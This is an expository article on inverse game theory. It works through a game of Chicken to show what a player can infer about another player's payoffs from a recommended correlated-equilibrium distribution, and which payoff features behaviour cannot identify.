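# Inferring another player's payoffs from a recommended joint distribution and observed play

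## The players, the recommended distribution and the question

Inverse game theory infers players' payoffs from their behaviour, usually their behaviour in equilibrium, whereas ordinary game theory takes the payoffs as known and predicts the behaviour. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) identifies the central question as which utility functions could have produced the observed behaviour. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) gives the example of an online shop that sees what its customers buy at each price but has only a rough idea of what the goods are worth to them.

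In one version of the problem, a mediator recommends an action to each of two players. The mediator draws the recommendations from a fixed probability distribution that both players know, and neither player gains by disobeying. One player, the agent, knows its own payoffs and wants to infer the other's. The other player's obedience is evidence about its payoffs, because a player with different payoffs might have refused the same recommendations. This evidence is weak because many payoffs are compatible with obedience, so the agent has to find out what those payoffs have in common.

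### A small game of Chicken

In a finite two-player game, each player has a finite list of actions. A joint action consists of one action for each player, and it gives each player a numerical payoff. A player's payoff vector lists that player's payoff for every joint action. Each player tries to maximise their expected payoff, which is the average of their payoffs weighted by the probabilities of the joint actions.

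In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each can give way (Chicken, or C) or keep going (Dare, or D). Each driver does best by daring while the other gives way, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Tsai and Han (2020), in *Achieving Correlated Equilibrium by Studying Opponent's Behavior Through Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a pair of neural networks on a game of this kind, and the payoffs below match their results. Player 1 is the agent, and its action comes first in each pair.

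| Joint action | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Recommended probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| (C, D) | 1/12 | 6/12 | 1/3 |
| (D, C) | 6/12 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| (D, D) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each player's payoffs add up to one, a normalisation that Tsai and Han adopt because they want to infer the ratios between payoffs. Their paper gives a second set of numbers in the description of the simulation, (5, 6, 3, 0)/14 for player 1. In the order printed, those numbers do not describe Chicken, because player 1 would do better with its first action whatever player 2 did, and would ignore any advice to take the second.

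### Recommendations that nobody gains by disobeying

The last column of the table is the recommended distribution, P. The mediator draws a joint action from P and privately tells each player its own action. A player told D can work out that the other was told C, since (D, D) has probability zero under P. If a player is told C, the other is equally likely to have been told C or D.

P is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying so long as the other obeys. The idea goes back to Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, although no mediator appears there: the players simply observe random events that may be related, and act on what they see. Forges and Ray (2024), in a retrospective also titled *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, trace how the version with recommendations grew out of this one and point out that the two lead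 to the same set of distributions. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, wrote the condition as a list of linear inequalities. For player 1, told to take action a and tempted by another action a′, it reads

Σ_b P(a, b) · [u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where b runs over player 2's actions and u₁ stands for player 1's payoffs. This is an obedience inequality, and there is one for every recommended action and every alternative to it. To derive it, take the probabilities that player 1 assigns to player 2's actions after hearing a, compute the expected gain from obeying, and multiply through by the probability of hearing a. The term in square brackets is a payoff gap: the difference between a player's payoffs from two of its actions, with the other player's action held fixed. Payoffs enter the condition only through such gaps.

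Player 1 cannot gain by disobeying either recommendation. When told C, it expects (5/12 + 1/12)/2 = 3/12 from obeying and (6/12 + 0)/2 = 3/12 from playing D, so it is indifferent. When told D, it gets 6/12 from obeying and 5/12 from playing C. The same holds for player 2 because the game is symmetric.

The tie in the first case arises because the distribution maximizes the players' total payoff among correlated equilibria. Forges and Ray give a formula for this equilibrium in games of Chicken, and for these payoffs it yields the three probabilities of one third in the table. If the mediator recommended (C, C) more often than (C, D), player 1 would gain by daring when told C. Aumann's 1987 example uses the same distribution with payoffs of 6, 2, 7 and 0, and there a player told to give way expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from daring. The same distribution can therefore leave one pair of players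 indifferent when told to give way and another pair strictly preferring to obey, so an observer who sees only the distribution cannot tell which pair is playing.

The players don't need an actual mediator. Aumann proved in 1987 that their actions follow a correlated equilibrium if they start from the same prior probabilities and each always maximises its expected payoff given what it privately knows. A traffic light can coordinate drivers in place of a mediator. Repeated play can also coordinate players, which is why a record of past play is relevant. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, states the result in terms of regret, which is how much more a player could have earned by following a different rule over the same past play. The frequencies in the record are a correlated equilibrium if and only if neither player could have gained by a rule of the form "whenever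 I did this, do that instead".

### When the players choose independently

A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players choose independently. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and the other gives way, for a total payoff of 7/12. In the third, each player dares with probability 1/2, so all four joint actions are equally likely and each player expects 3/12. Under P, each player expects 4/12. The total of 8/12 is higher than in any Nash equilibrium, so no lottery over Nash equilibria could produce P.

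Correlation matters for inference as well as welfare. Suppose an observer of play under P noted only that each player gives way two thirds of the time, and assumed that the players choose independently. In a Nash equilibrium, a player who mixes between two actions must be indifferent between them. If player 1 gives way two thirds of the time, player 2 is indifferent only if player 2 gains twice as much from giving way when player 1 dares as from daring when player 1 gives way. In fact the two gains are equal, at 1/12 each. Even with perfect data, the observer would get the ratio wrong by a factor of two because they ignored which actions occur together.

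Two relaxations of correlated equilibrium are common in the literature. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by rejecting the mediator in advance and committing to one fixed action. Forges and Ray note that this condition is equivalent to ordinary correlated equilibrium when each player has only two actions. In an approximate equilibrium, a player can gain at most a small amount ε by deviating. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) define this version in terms of regret in *Computational Rationalization*.

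### What the agent knows

The assumptions about who knows what in *Learning When to Take Advice* (Hines and Larson, 2012) suit this problem well. The mediator knows everyone's payoffs. Both players know the available actions, the distribution P and, if they play repeatedly, all past actions. Neither player knows the other's payoffs or recommendations.

The agent can therefore check its own obedience inequalities but not the other player's. Hines and Larson give an example in which a mediator announces the probabilities 2/18, 10/18, 1/18 and 5/18 for the four joint actions of a small game. Agent 1 calculates that it has no reason to disobey. Agent 2 would gain by disobeying, but agent 1 cannot learn this from the announcement or its own payoffs. So when the agent reasons from the premise that P is an equilibrium for both players, it has to assume that the other player's inequalities hold.

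A log of play helps an agent check whether the players are following the mediator. In the same example, agent 2 abandons the advice and plays at random, and agent 1 compares the frequencies over 2,100 rounds with the announced ones. The test statistic is about 5,953, above the 6.25 threshold for concluding that somebody has stopped following the advice. If the agent already knows P exactly and both players obey, the log is just a sample from P, so it adds evidence that the other player obeys but not about why.

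Tsai and Han's agents are in a similar position but have no all-knowing mediator. Their two networks adjust a shared distribution in steps of 0.005 and, after about 170 rounds of training, settle on a probability of 1/3 for each of three outcomes. Player 1 then works alone from its own payoff vector and P, and Tsai and Han report that it recovers player 2's payoffs, (5, 6, 1, 0)/12, without error. It also uses several rules about how the two players' payoffs relate, because the obedience inequalities alone would not have been enough.

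### What the estimate is for

Most uses involve a situation that has not happened yet. Waugh and colleagues want to predict how the same players would behave in a similar game that nobody has observed. Hartline's review covers online advertising auctions, where estimates of what a click is worth to a bidder help to forecast bids after a change in supply. Tsai and Han want to compute an equilibrium for two players who have never met, using payoffs inferred from each one's dealings with a third player. An agent proposing a new agreement might also want to know beforehand whether the other player would be better off under it. Economists often want to know the motives themselves. Waugh and colleagues mention work on whether makers of breakfast cereal were fixing prices.

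These purposes do not all need the same thing, and much confusion comes from treating "recovering the payoffs" as a single task.

The least demanding aim is to find a payoff vector that fits the behaviour, meaning that P would be an equilibrium if those were the payoffs. All the vectors that fit make up the feasible payoff set. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* aims to recover this whole set for players in a Nash equilibrium. The trouble with fit as an aim is that it is too easy to achieve. A player whose payoffs are all zero never gains by disobeying, so the zero vector fits every distribution. Less trivial vectors can also fit P and still mislead. The entries of (5, 6, 4, 0)/15 sum to one, and a player 2 with these payoffs would do strictly better by obeying either recommendation under P. But suppose the mediator moves to a new distribution, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0).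 Under the fitted vector, a player 2 told C expects 14/45 from obeying and 12/45 from daring, so it obeys. Under its true payoffs, it expects 11/36 from obeying and 12/36 from daring, so it dares.

A more useful aim is a payoff vector equivalent to the true one. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) counts two games as equivalent if each player's payoffs in one come from its payoffs in the other by multiplying them all by the same positive number and then adding an amount that depends only on the other player's action. Neither step can change which action is best, whatever the player believes about its opponent. For player 2 in Chicken, multiplying the true payoffs (5, 6, 1, 0)/12 by 6 and then subtracting 5/2 from the two that go with player 1 giving way produces the equivalent vector (0, 1, 1, 0)/2. An agent with this vector could correctly predict whether player 2 would obey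 any distribution a mediator might recommend.

An agent that relied on the equivalent vector could still make a bad proposal. Player 2's true payoff is 5/12 at (C, C) and 1/12 at (D, C), but the equivalent vector gives 0 and 1/2, which reverses the preference. The unit and zero point of a payoff scale are conventions, but the order in which a player ranks the joint actions is not. The agent would expect player 2 to reject a move from (D, C) to (C, C), even though it would multiply player 2's payoff by five. To judge whether the other player would welcome a change in the agent's own behaviour, the agent needs payoffs closer to the true ones.

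A method can therefore do well on one aim and badly on another, so a careful experimenter scores them separately. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) do this in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, using a game of Chicken whose payoffs depend on weights they chose between 0.3 and 0.7. One score measures how closely the predicted distribution matches the observed one, and the other measures how far the estimated weights are from the true ones. After 2,000 observations, the most accurate of their three methods was still off by 0.084 on average on the second score. For simulated traffic with no mediator to coordinate the drivers, they report only the first kind of score. Their model predicted 72.6 per cent of the drivers' actions correctly, which is a fair result for prediction but does not show what the drivers wanted.

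## What the other player's obedience says about its payoffs

To infer the other player's payoffs, the agent treats them as the unknowns in the obedience inequalities and P as known. When player 2 hears action j and considers switching to action k, its inequality is

Σ_i P(i, j) · [u₂(i, j) − u₂(i, k)] ≥ 0,

where i runs over player 1's actions and u₂ stands for player 2's payoffs. The probabilities are known numbers, so the left-hand side is a sum of unknown payoffs with known weights. The unknowns never multiply one another, which makes the inequality linear.

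Player 2's feasible payoff set is therefore a convex cone, meaning that any positive multiple of a vector that fits also fits, and so does the sum of any two vectors that fit. If an agent finds two quite different payoff vectors that explain the same obedience, it must also accept every sum of positive multiples of them.

A player with n actions faces n(n − 1) inequalities (Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal, 2022, *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria*). In Chicken, each player faces two. If each player had ten actions, the agent would have 90 inequalities to constrain the other player's 100 unknown payoffs.

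### Player 2's payoffs in Chicken

Player 2's payoffs are a, b, c and d for the joint actions (C, C), (C, D), (D, C) and (D, D), with player 1's action listed first. When player 2 hears C, obeying earns it a or c with equal probability, and playing D earns it b or d with equal probability. It therefore obeys only if a + c ≥ b + d. When player 2 hears D, player 1 must have heard C, so player 2 obeys only if b ≥ a.

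Two payoff gaps are enough to express both conditions. Let x = b − a, which is what player 2 gains by daring when player 1 gives way, and let y = c − d, which is what it gains by giving way when player 1 dares. The two conditions become

x ≥ 0 and y ≥ x.

So the agent learns that player 2 does not lose by daring against a driver who gives way, and that avoiding a crash is worth at least as much to player 2 as any gain from daring. It learns nothing else from obedience to P. The scale of the payoffs is a convention, so only the ratio x/y matters for predicting obedience. Unless both gaps are zero, this ratio can be anything from 0 to 1.

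Drivers with very different payoffs would also obey P. An example is the drivers in Brandenburg and colleagues' version of Chicken with traffic lights, for whom driving on while the other stops is worth 1, stopping is worth 0 and a crash is worth −99.

| Player 2's payoffs (a, b, c, d) | x | y | x/y |
|---|---|---|---|
| True payoffs, (5, 6, 1, 0)/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |
| Aumann's 1987 example, (6, 7, 2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
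| The misleading fit from the previous section, (5, 6, 4, 0)/15 | 1/15 | 4/15 | 1/4 |
| Traffic lights, (0, 1, 0, −99) | 1 | 99 | 1/99 |

Obedience to P still gives the agent information about player 2's payoffs. Suppose the agent initially knew nothing about these payoffs and modeled the four numbers as independent draws from the same bell curve. The point (x, y) would then be equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The feasible region is the wedge between the vertical axis and the diagonal, which covers 45 of the 360 degrees, so obedience would rule out seven eighths of what the agent had thought possible.

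How much the agent learns depends on the recommended distribution. If the four joint actions have probabilities (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄), the same derivation gives p₃y ≥ p₁x when player 2 hears C and p₂x ≥ p₄y when it hears D. If the gaps and probabilities are positive, x/y must lie between p₄/p₂ and p₃/p₁. Under the distribution (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), which is also an equilibrium for the true payoffs, the ratio must be between 1/3 and 1. P gives no lower limit above zero because it never recommends a crash. Under the new distribution, player 2 dares despite some risk of a crash, so its gain from daring cannot be negligible.

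When the players mix independently and all four probabilities are 1/4, the two limits on the ratio are equal, so the ratio is exactly 1. A player who mixes in a Nash equilibrium is indifferent between the actions, which gives the observer an equation for the payoffs, whereas a recommendation that the player strictly prefers to obey gives only a bound.

The true payoffs have x = y, the tie noted earlier for a player told C, so they lie on the edge of the wedge. According to Calvó-Armengol's *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games*, the correlated equilibria of a game such as Chicken form a solid with five corners. The formulas that Aguirre Salazar and colleagues take from that work show that P is one of the corners for the true payoffs.

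An agent that chose a vector from the middle of the wedge would therefore underestimate how tempted player 2 is to dare. With a ratio of 1/2, it would expect player 2 to keep obeying even if the mediator recommended (C, C) twice as often as (D, C), but player 2 would actually disobey as soon as (C, C) became more frequent than (D, C). Because the true payoffs lie on the edge of the wedge, an agent that estimated P from a finite log would also exclude them whenever (C, C) happened to appear more often than (D, C).

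### The agent's own payoffs drop out

Player 1's payoffs do not appear in these conditions. Brandenburg and colleagues write out all four inequalities for a general two-player game with two actions per player. Two contain only player 1's payoff gaps, and the other two contain only player 2's.

A player usually cares about its rival's payoffs because they help it predict what the rival will do. Here player 2 works out how likely player 1 is to dare from P and its own recommendation, so it doesn't need to know player 1's payoffs.

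The feasible set for the pair of players is therefore a product, meaning that any vector feasible for player 1 can be paired with any vector feasible for player 2. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* writes the set in this form for Nash equilibria, and the obedience inequalities split in the same way. Suppose the agent discovered that its own payoffs were those of the traffic-light driver, not (5, 1, 6, 0)/12. P would still be an equilibrium for it, and its list of candidate vectors for player 2 would not change. Without further assumptions, the agent's own payoffs don't help it infer the other player's.

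The mediator used both players' payoffs to choose P, so player 1 could use its own payoffs to infer something about player 2's, but only with an assumption about how the mediator chooses among equilibria. For example, player 1 might notice that P leaves it exactly indifferent on hearing C and suspect that the mediator pushed both players to the limit of what they would accept. That suspicion is correct in this game, but it doesn't follow from the premise that P is an equilibrium. The other way to make player 1's payoffs informative is to assume a direct link between the two players' payoffs, for instance that one player's gain is the other's loss.

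Tsai and Han added their rules about how the two players' payoffs relate because of this difficulty. They look for the payoff vector that gives player 2 the largest expected payoff under P, subject to the obedience inequalities. They argue that with those inequalities alone, the calculation treats each player's decisions as independent of the other's, and the solution will never equal the true payoffs. "Never" is too strong for their own example. Under their convention that payoffs are non-negative and sum to one, player 2's expected payoff is (a + b + c)/3, or (1 − d)/3. Every feasible vector with d = 0 reaches the maximum of 1/3, including the true payoffs and (5, 6, 4, 0)/15, so the method can return the true payoffs but does not single them out.

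### Finding a vector that fits

In Chicken, two inequalities define the feasible set. Larger games need a computer, but the computation is manageable because the constraints are linear. Ratliff, Bestick and colleagues (2013), in *An inverse correlated equilibrium framework for utility learning in multiplayer, noncooperative settings*, formulated the problem as a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. They assumed that each player's payoffs depend on a few parameters and computed the range of parameters consistent with correlated equilibrium play. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, worked out the extent to which this approach works for games with many players.

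Their first step is to write each obedience inequality in matrix form, pᵀCu ≥ 0. Here p is the list of recommended probabilities, u is one player's payoff vector, and C is a matrix of zeros, ones and minus ones. There is a separate C for each player and each pair of actions. Each row of C corresponds to a joint action that the mediator might recommend. If that recommendation includes the action in question, the row has a 1 in the column for the payoff from obeying and a −1 in the column for the payoff from switching. All the other rows are zero. (The entries printed in the paper do not reproduce the inequality, but these do.) Multiplying p by C leaves one coefficient for each unknown payoff. For player 2 in Chicken the coefficients are:

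| Player 2 hears | It considers | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | D | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| D | C | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

These rows are the two conditions a + c ≥ b + d and b ≥ a again, divided by three.

The second step is to exclude the all-zero vector, which satisfies every inequality of this kind. Kuleshov and Schrijvers do this by requiring the unknowns to sum to one, but that still allows a player that gets 1/4 whatever happens, and such a player has no reason to disobey any recommendation. To address this, they suggest requiring non-negative payoffs and choosing the vector with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. But entropy is greatest when all the entries are equal, so in Chicken their rule would select (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), the constant payoffs it was meant to avoid.

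We want to exclude a player that is indifferent between its actions in every situation, and Kuleshov and Schrijvers use a condition of this sort later in the paper. It is easy to impose in Chicken. The inequalities already guarantee y ≥ x ≥ 0, so player 2 is indifferent in every situation unless y is positive. The agent can therefore set y = 1 to fix the scale, which leaves only x unknown, between 0 and 1.

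The third step is to minimise some function of the payoffs, subject to the obedience inequalities and the condition on the sum. The analyst can choose the function to express prior beliefs about the payoffs. An analyst who only wants to know whether any payoffs fit can set the function to zero and look for any point that meets the constraints. If the same players appear in several games, the analyst includes the inequalities from every game. Kuleshov and Schrijvers give the example of drivers who use the same road network every day, with different roads closed on different days.

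### Games with many players

With two players, solvers can handle the program, which has one unknown for each joint action. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. Twenty players with two actions each have 1,048,576 joint actions, so it is hard even to write down one player's payoff vector.

Most games of interest have a shorter description. In a graphical game, a player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours in a network. If every player has two actions, the payoffs of a player with three neighbours can be described with 16 numbers, however many others are playing. In a congestion game, a driver's payoff depends on how many cars use each road on its route, so it can be described by the delay on each road at each level of traffic. Kuleshov and Schrijvers call these numbers v and write the full payoff vector as u = Ov, where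 the matrix O records which of the numbers count towards the payoff at each joint action. The obedience inequality becomes pᵀCOv ≥ 0.

Both C and O are far too large to write down, but their product with p is a short list, with one coefficient for each entry of v, and it can be computed directly. When the players choose independently, the coefficient on "road e with five cars" is the probability that the road carries five cars if the driver takes the recommended route, minus the probability that it does so if the driver switches. To find these probabilities, one goes through the other drivers one at a time and updates the chance of each possible number of cars, which takes little work even with hundreds of drivers. For a graphical game, one multiplies the neighbours' probabilities. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that whenever these coefficients can be computed quickly, the whole inference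 takes time polynomial in the size of the game's short description. They check this condition for graphical, congestion, scheduling and network design games, among others.

P also needs a short description, since it would otherwise be a list of a million probabilities. Kuleshov and Schrijvers assume that P is a mixture of a manageable number of distributions, and that the players choose independently in each one. The coefficients for the mixture are then sums of the coefficients for its parts. In Chicken, P is a mixture of this kind with three equally likely parts, each of which puts probability 1 on a single joint action.

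Equilibria of this form always exist in these games. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden developed a polynomial-time algorithm for finding them in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*. The algorithm could miss an exact equilibrium, and Jiang and Leyton-Brown fixed this in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*. An observer who already has the distribution doesn't need to run either version.

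For congestion games, Kuleshov and Schrijvers add the constraint that corresponding parameters have the same value for every player. An agent that knows how much a delay lowers its own payoff would then know how much it lowers everyone else's, but it would learn this from the added constraint, not from anybody's obedience.

### When the structure is also unknown

So far the observer has known which players' actions each payoff depends on. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show that the problem becomes NP-hard if the observer has to work this out too. A polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody has found such a method.

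Kuleshov and Schrijvers's proof builds on 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The task is to choose truth values that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". They create one player for each letter, with the actions True and False, and an extra player with only one action. They then create one game for each clause. In each game, one of the three players named in the clause is linked to the extra player, but the observer does not know which. A player's payoffs may depend on whether it is linked, but are otherwise the same in every game.

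The observer also sees how everyone plays. In the game for the clause above, A plays True, B plays False and C plays True. In the games whose clauses do not mention A, player A cannot have the link, and by construction it plays True in one of these games and False in the rest. Both choices can be optimal only if A is indifferent when it has no link. The observer assumes that every player cares about its action in some situation, so A must strictly prefer one action when it has the link.

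The observer has to choose a link for each game. If it links A in one game where A plays True and in another where A plays False, no payoffs can fit, because A would have to prefer both. A set of links that works picks one part of each clause without requiring any letter to be both true and false, so it solves the puzzle. The payoffs would be easy to find if the links were known. The problem is hard because the number of possible combinations of links multiplies with each new game. An agent that faces a single opponent over a known list of actions does not have this problem.

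### Why fitting can be easier than computing

A Nash equilibrium always exists, but finding one is PPAD-hard even with two players, which means that no polynomial-time method is known. Kuleshov and Schrijvers's method still fits payoffs to a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium.

Computing an equilibrium is circular because each player's behaviour must be optimal given the others' behaviour, which is also unknown. An observer who sees the equilibrium avoids this problem and only has to check, for each player, whether some payoffs would make that player's behaviour optimal given what the others do. The other players' payoffs don't affect the answer, so the observer can consider each player separately.

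In games with short lists of actions, computing a correlated equilibrium from payoffs and inferring payoffs from one are both easy. In richer games, one direction may again be harder than the other. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, study players who choose from a continuous region of strategies instead of a list. They prove that when these regions are polytopes (flat-faced shapes in any number of dimensions), computing even an approximate correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Kuleshov and Schrijvers's theorem does not extend to such games as it stands, because a player with infinitely many alternatives has infinitely many obedience inequalities.

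The advantage of fitting also depends on knowing the distribution. If the observer has to estimate the behaviour and the payoffs together, the inequalities contain products of unknowns, and the feasible combinations no longer form a convex set. Waugh and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to predict behaviour while requiring it to be rational for unknown payoffs. They solved it by finding an equivalent set of constraints without the payoffs.

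Aguirre Salazar and colleagues go further and argue that inference from quantal response equilibria, in which players choose better actions more often but not always, is generally intractable because these equilibria are as hard to compute as Nash equilibria. That reason alone is not enough, since Nash equilibria are just as hard to compute and it is easy to fit payoffs to them. The concern is fair for methods that guess a payoff vector, compute the equilibrium it implies, compare this with the data and guess again, because they have to solve the hard problem at every guess.

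## What behaviour cannot reveal, and when payoffs are unique

An agent that has found a payoff vector compatible with P must still decide which features of the vector to believe. A feature of player 2's payoffs is identified if it has the same value in every payoff vector that fits the exact distribution and the stated assumptions. In Chicken, obedience to P implies x ≥ 0 in every feasible vector, which identifies that player 2 does not lose by daring when player 1 gives way, but the ratio x/y is not identified because it can take any value from 0 to 1.

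The definition takes P as known exactly, so more observed play cannot identify anything that P leaves open. A new assumption can identify more, because it removes vectors from the feasible set. For example, an agent that assumed player 2 to be indifferent on hearing C would conclude that x/y = 1. That is right, but the agent could not have checked it against P.

### Changes that leave every incentive intact

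Some features of the payoffs are out of reach whatever equilibrium the players are in. In the notation of the obedience inequalities, moving to an equivalent payoff vector changes player 2's payoffs from u₂ to

u₂′(i, j) = α · u₂(i, j) + w(i),

where i is player 1's action, j is player 2's action, α is any positive number and w(i) is any amount that depends only on what player 1 does. If w(i) is the same for every i, it is simply a constant added to all the payoffs.

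Player 2's obedience inequalities depend on payoffs only through the gaps u₂′(i, j) − u₂′(i, k). The amount w(i) appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves α times the original gap. The left-hand side of each inequality is therefore multiplied by α, so the inequality holds after the change exactly when it held before.

*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) gives an example in which player 1's best strategies stay the same if we multiply all her payoffs by five, or if we add ten dollars to her payoff whenever player 2 plays his third strategy. Whether she gets the ten dollars depends entirely on him, so it gives her no reason to choose one action over another.

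Tewolde also proved that, among recipes that convert the payoffs one at a time, only those of the form above preserve the Nash equilibria of every game. The result covers even recipes that treat entries differently, for instance by raising one entry to the fifth power and taking the absolute value of another.

In a particular game, other payoff changes may also be undetectable. Suppose player 2 does better by daring whatever player 1 does, so that x is positive and y is negative. It will dare whether y is −1 or −100, so no equilibrium can distinguish the two values. Morris and Ui, in *Best Response Equivalence*, therefore distinguish games that have the same best responses from games that meet the stricter condition that their payoffs differ only by a multiplier and an amount like w(i). For player 2 in Chicken, the two conditions are equivalent, because its best action switches at a particular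 probability of player 1 giving way, and that probability fixes x/y.

Adding w(i) makes no difference under many other theories of behaviour. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) lists the logit form of quantal response equilibrium, rationalizability (players avoid actions that no reasonable belief could justify) and level-k reasoning (each player assumes that the other reasons one step less deeply). In a logit model, multiplying the payoffs changes how often a player errs, so random errors can provide information about the size of the payoff gaps, but not about w(i).

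All of this assumes that payoffs measure what the player is trying to maximise on average, and amounts of money may not. Suppose (5, 6, 1, 0) are sums of money, and a cautious player 2 maximises the expected square root of its winnings. It would obey P, but if the sums were (0, 1, 6, 5), it would disobey on hearing C, because √0 + √6 ≈ 2.45 is less than √1 + √5 ≈ 3.24. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* argues that if players never respond to such additions of money, they must be neutral towards risk.

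### How much a player cares about what the other does

For player 2 in Chicken, w(i) consists of two amounts, one for when player 1 gives way and one for when player 1 dares. Subtracting 5/12 in the first case and adding 5/12 in the second changes the true vector (5, 6, 1, 0)/12 to (0, 1, 6, 5)/12. Both gaps are still 1/12, and the payoffs still sum to one.

| Joint action | Player 2, true payoffs | Player 2, equivalent payoffs | Both players' total, true | Both players' total, equivalent |
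|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 5/12 | 0 | 10/12 | 5/12 |
| (C, D) | 6/12 | 1/12 | 7/12 | 2/12 |
| (D, C) | 1/12 | 6/12 | 7/12 | 12/12 |
| (D, D) | 0 | 5/12 | 0 | 5/12 |

Player 2 wants player 1 to give way under the true payoffs, but to dare under the equivalent ones. The equivalent payoffs add 5/12 to player 2's payoff when player 1 dares and subtract 5/12 when player 1 gives way. Nobody watching the two drivers could tell which of the two sets of payoffs player 2 has.

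Knowing about the bet would be necessary for any purpose beyond predicting player 2's actions. For example, a planner who wanted to maximise the total payoff would recommend (C, C) under the true payoffs and (D, C) under the equivalent ones.

The agent could also make a bad proposal, as described earlier, or choose the wrong threat. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) points out that adding a function of the other players' actions to a player's payoffs can change the other players' ability to punish that player for deviating. Under the true payoffs, player 1 punishes player 2 by always daring, which leaves player 2 with at most 1/12. Under the equivalent payoffs, always daring would guarantee player 2 at least 5/12, so player 1 would have to punish player 2 by always giving way.

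In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) call the part of a game made up of amounts like w(i) its nonstrategic component. For each action of player 1, this component is the average of player 2's payoffs over player 2's own actions. For the true payoffs, the average is 11/24 when player 1 gives way and 1/24 when player 1 dares. Subtracting these averages leaves (−1, 1, 1, −1)/24. For the equivalent payoffs, the two averages are swapped and the remainder is the same.

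The remainder describes a driver who wants to do the opposite of what player 1 does. An agent could learn at most this remainder, up to scale, from player 2's equilibrium behaviour in this game. Candogan and colleagues prove that every game has exactly one normalised counterpart with the same gaps and with averages of zero. They also show that the nonstrategic component, which normalisation removes, takes up 2h of the 2h² dimensions in a two-player game with h actions each. In Chicken, that is half of the payoff dimensions.

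The averages depend partly on how we count actions. If we counted daring in the left lane and daring in the right lane as separate actions with the same payoffs, player 2's average when player 1 gives way would rise from 11/24 to 17/36, even though the drivers had not changed. *Decomposition of games* (2019) argues for a class of decompositions that give an analyst the same result whether they transform a game before or after splitting it. The gaps are the same under any of these conventions.

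Other choices of w(i) can remove even the conflict in Chicken. Suppose we subtract 6/12 from player 2's payoffs when player 1 gives way and 1/12 when player 1 dares, and do the same for player 1 with the roles reversed. Each player then gets 0 if exactly one of them dares and −1/12 otherwise. Their interests are now identical, like those of two people trying to get through a doorway without colliding or both standing back, but the game has exactly the same equilibria as Chicken.

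P is better than a coin toss for the drivers but worse for the people at the door. The drivers expect 4/12 each under P, compared with 3.5/12 if a coin toss decides who dares. At the door, both people stand back a third of the time under P, which lowers each person's expected payoff by 1/36. The coin toss avoids this loss. Candogan and colleagues prove more generally that changing only the nonstrategic component can turn any game into one where the equilibria in which nobody randomises are exactly the outcomes that nobody could improve on without hurting somebody else. An observer therefore cannot tell from the players' behaviour alone whether they are stuck in a bad equilibrium.

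#### Why a normalisation does not help

Tsai and Han's convention that each player's payoffs sum to one gives the agent one equation for three unknowns, two amounts and a scale. Multiplying the true vector by 3/4 and adding 1/16 to every entry gives (6, 7, 2, 1)/16, which also sums to one. Player 2's payoff at (C, C) is five times its payoff at (D, C) under the true vector and three times under the new one. Behaviour therefore cannot identify ratios between payoffs, though it can identify ratios between payoff gaps.

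Also requiring the payoffs to be non-negative doesn't narrow them down much. When player 2 gives way, its true gain from player 1 also giving way is 4/12. Among the equivalent payoff vectors that satisfy both conventions, this gain ranges from −1/2 to just under 1/2.

Economists who study whether firms enter a market often set the payoff from staying out to zero. Liu, Vuong and Xu (2018) justify this in *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* by observing that a model with separate payoffs for entering and staying out predicts the same choices as a model with only the difference between them. In Chicken, the same convention sets player 2's payoff from giving way to zero, which produces (0, 1, 0, −1)/12. This doesn't affect predictions of what player 2 will do, but taken literally, it means that player 2, when giving way, doesn't care whether the other driver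 does too, when in fact player 2 cares a great deal.

The unknown scale also makes it hard for the agent to compare payoffs between players. Player 2 would behave the same way if its payoffs were ten times as large, but the joint action with the largest total payoff would then be (C, D) instead of (C, C). To add the two players' payoffs, the agent needs a common unit, which it can't infer from behaviour.

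### What different equilibria reveal

No equilibrium can reveal w(i) or the scale, so we compare equilibria by what each reveals about the direction of the point (x, y). Every distribution below is an equilibrium under the true payoffs. The last column shows how many of the 360 degrees of possible directions remain after the agent learns that player 2 follows the distribution's recommendations.

| Probabilities of (C, C), (C, D), (D, C), (D, D) | What the agent learns | Directions left |
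|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0), a pure equilibrium | x ≥ 0 | 180° |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0), a coin toss between pure equilibria | x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 | 90° |
| P = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) | y ≥ x ≥ 0 | 45° |
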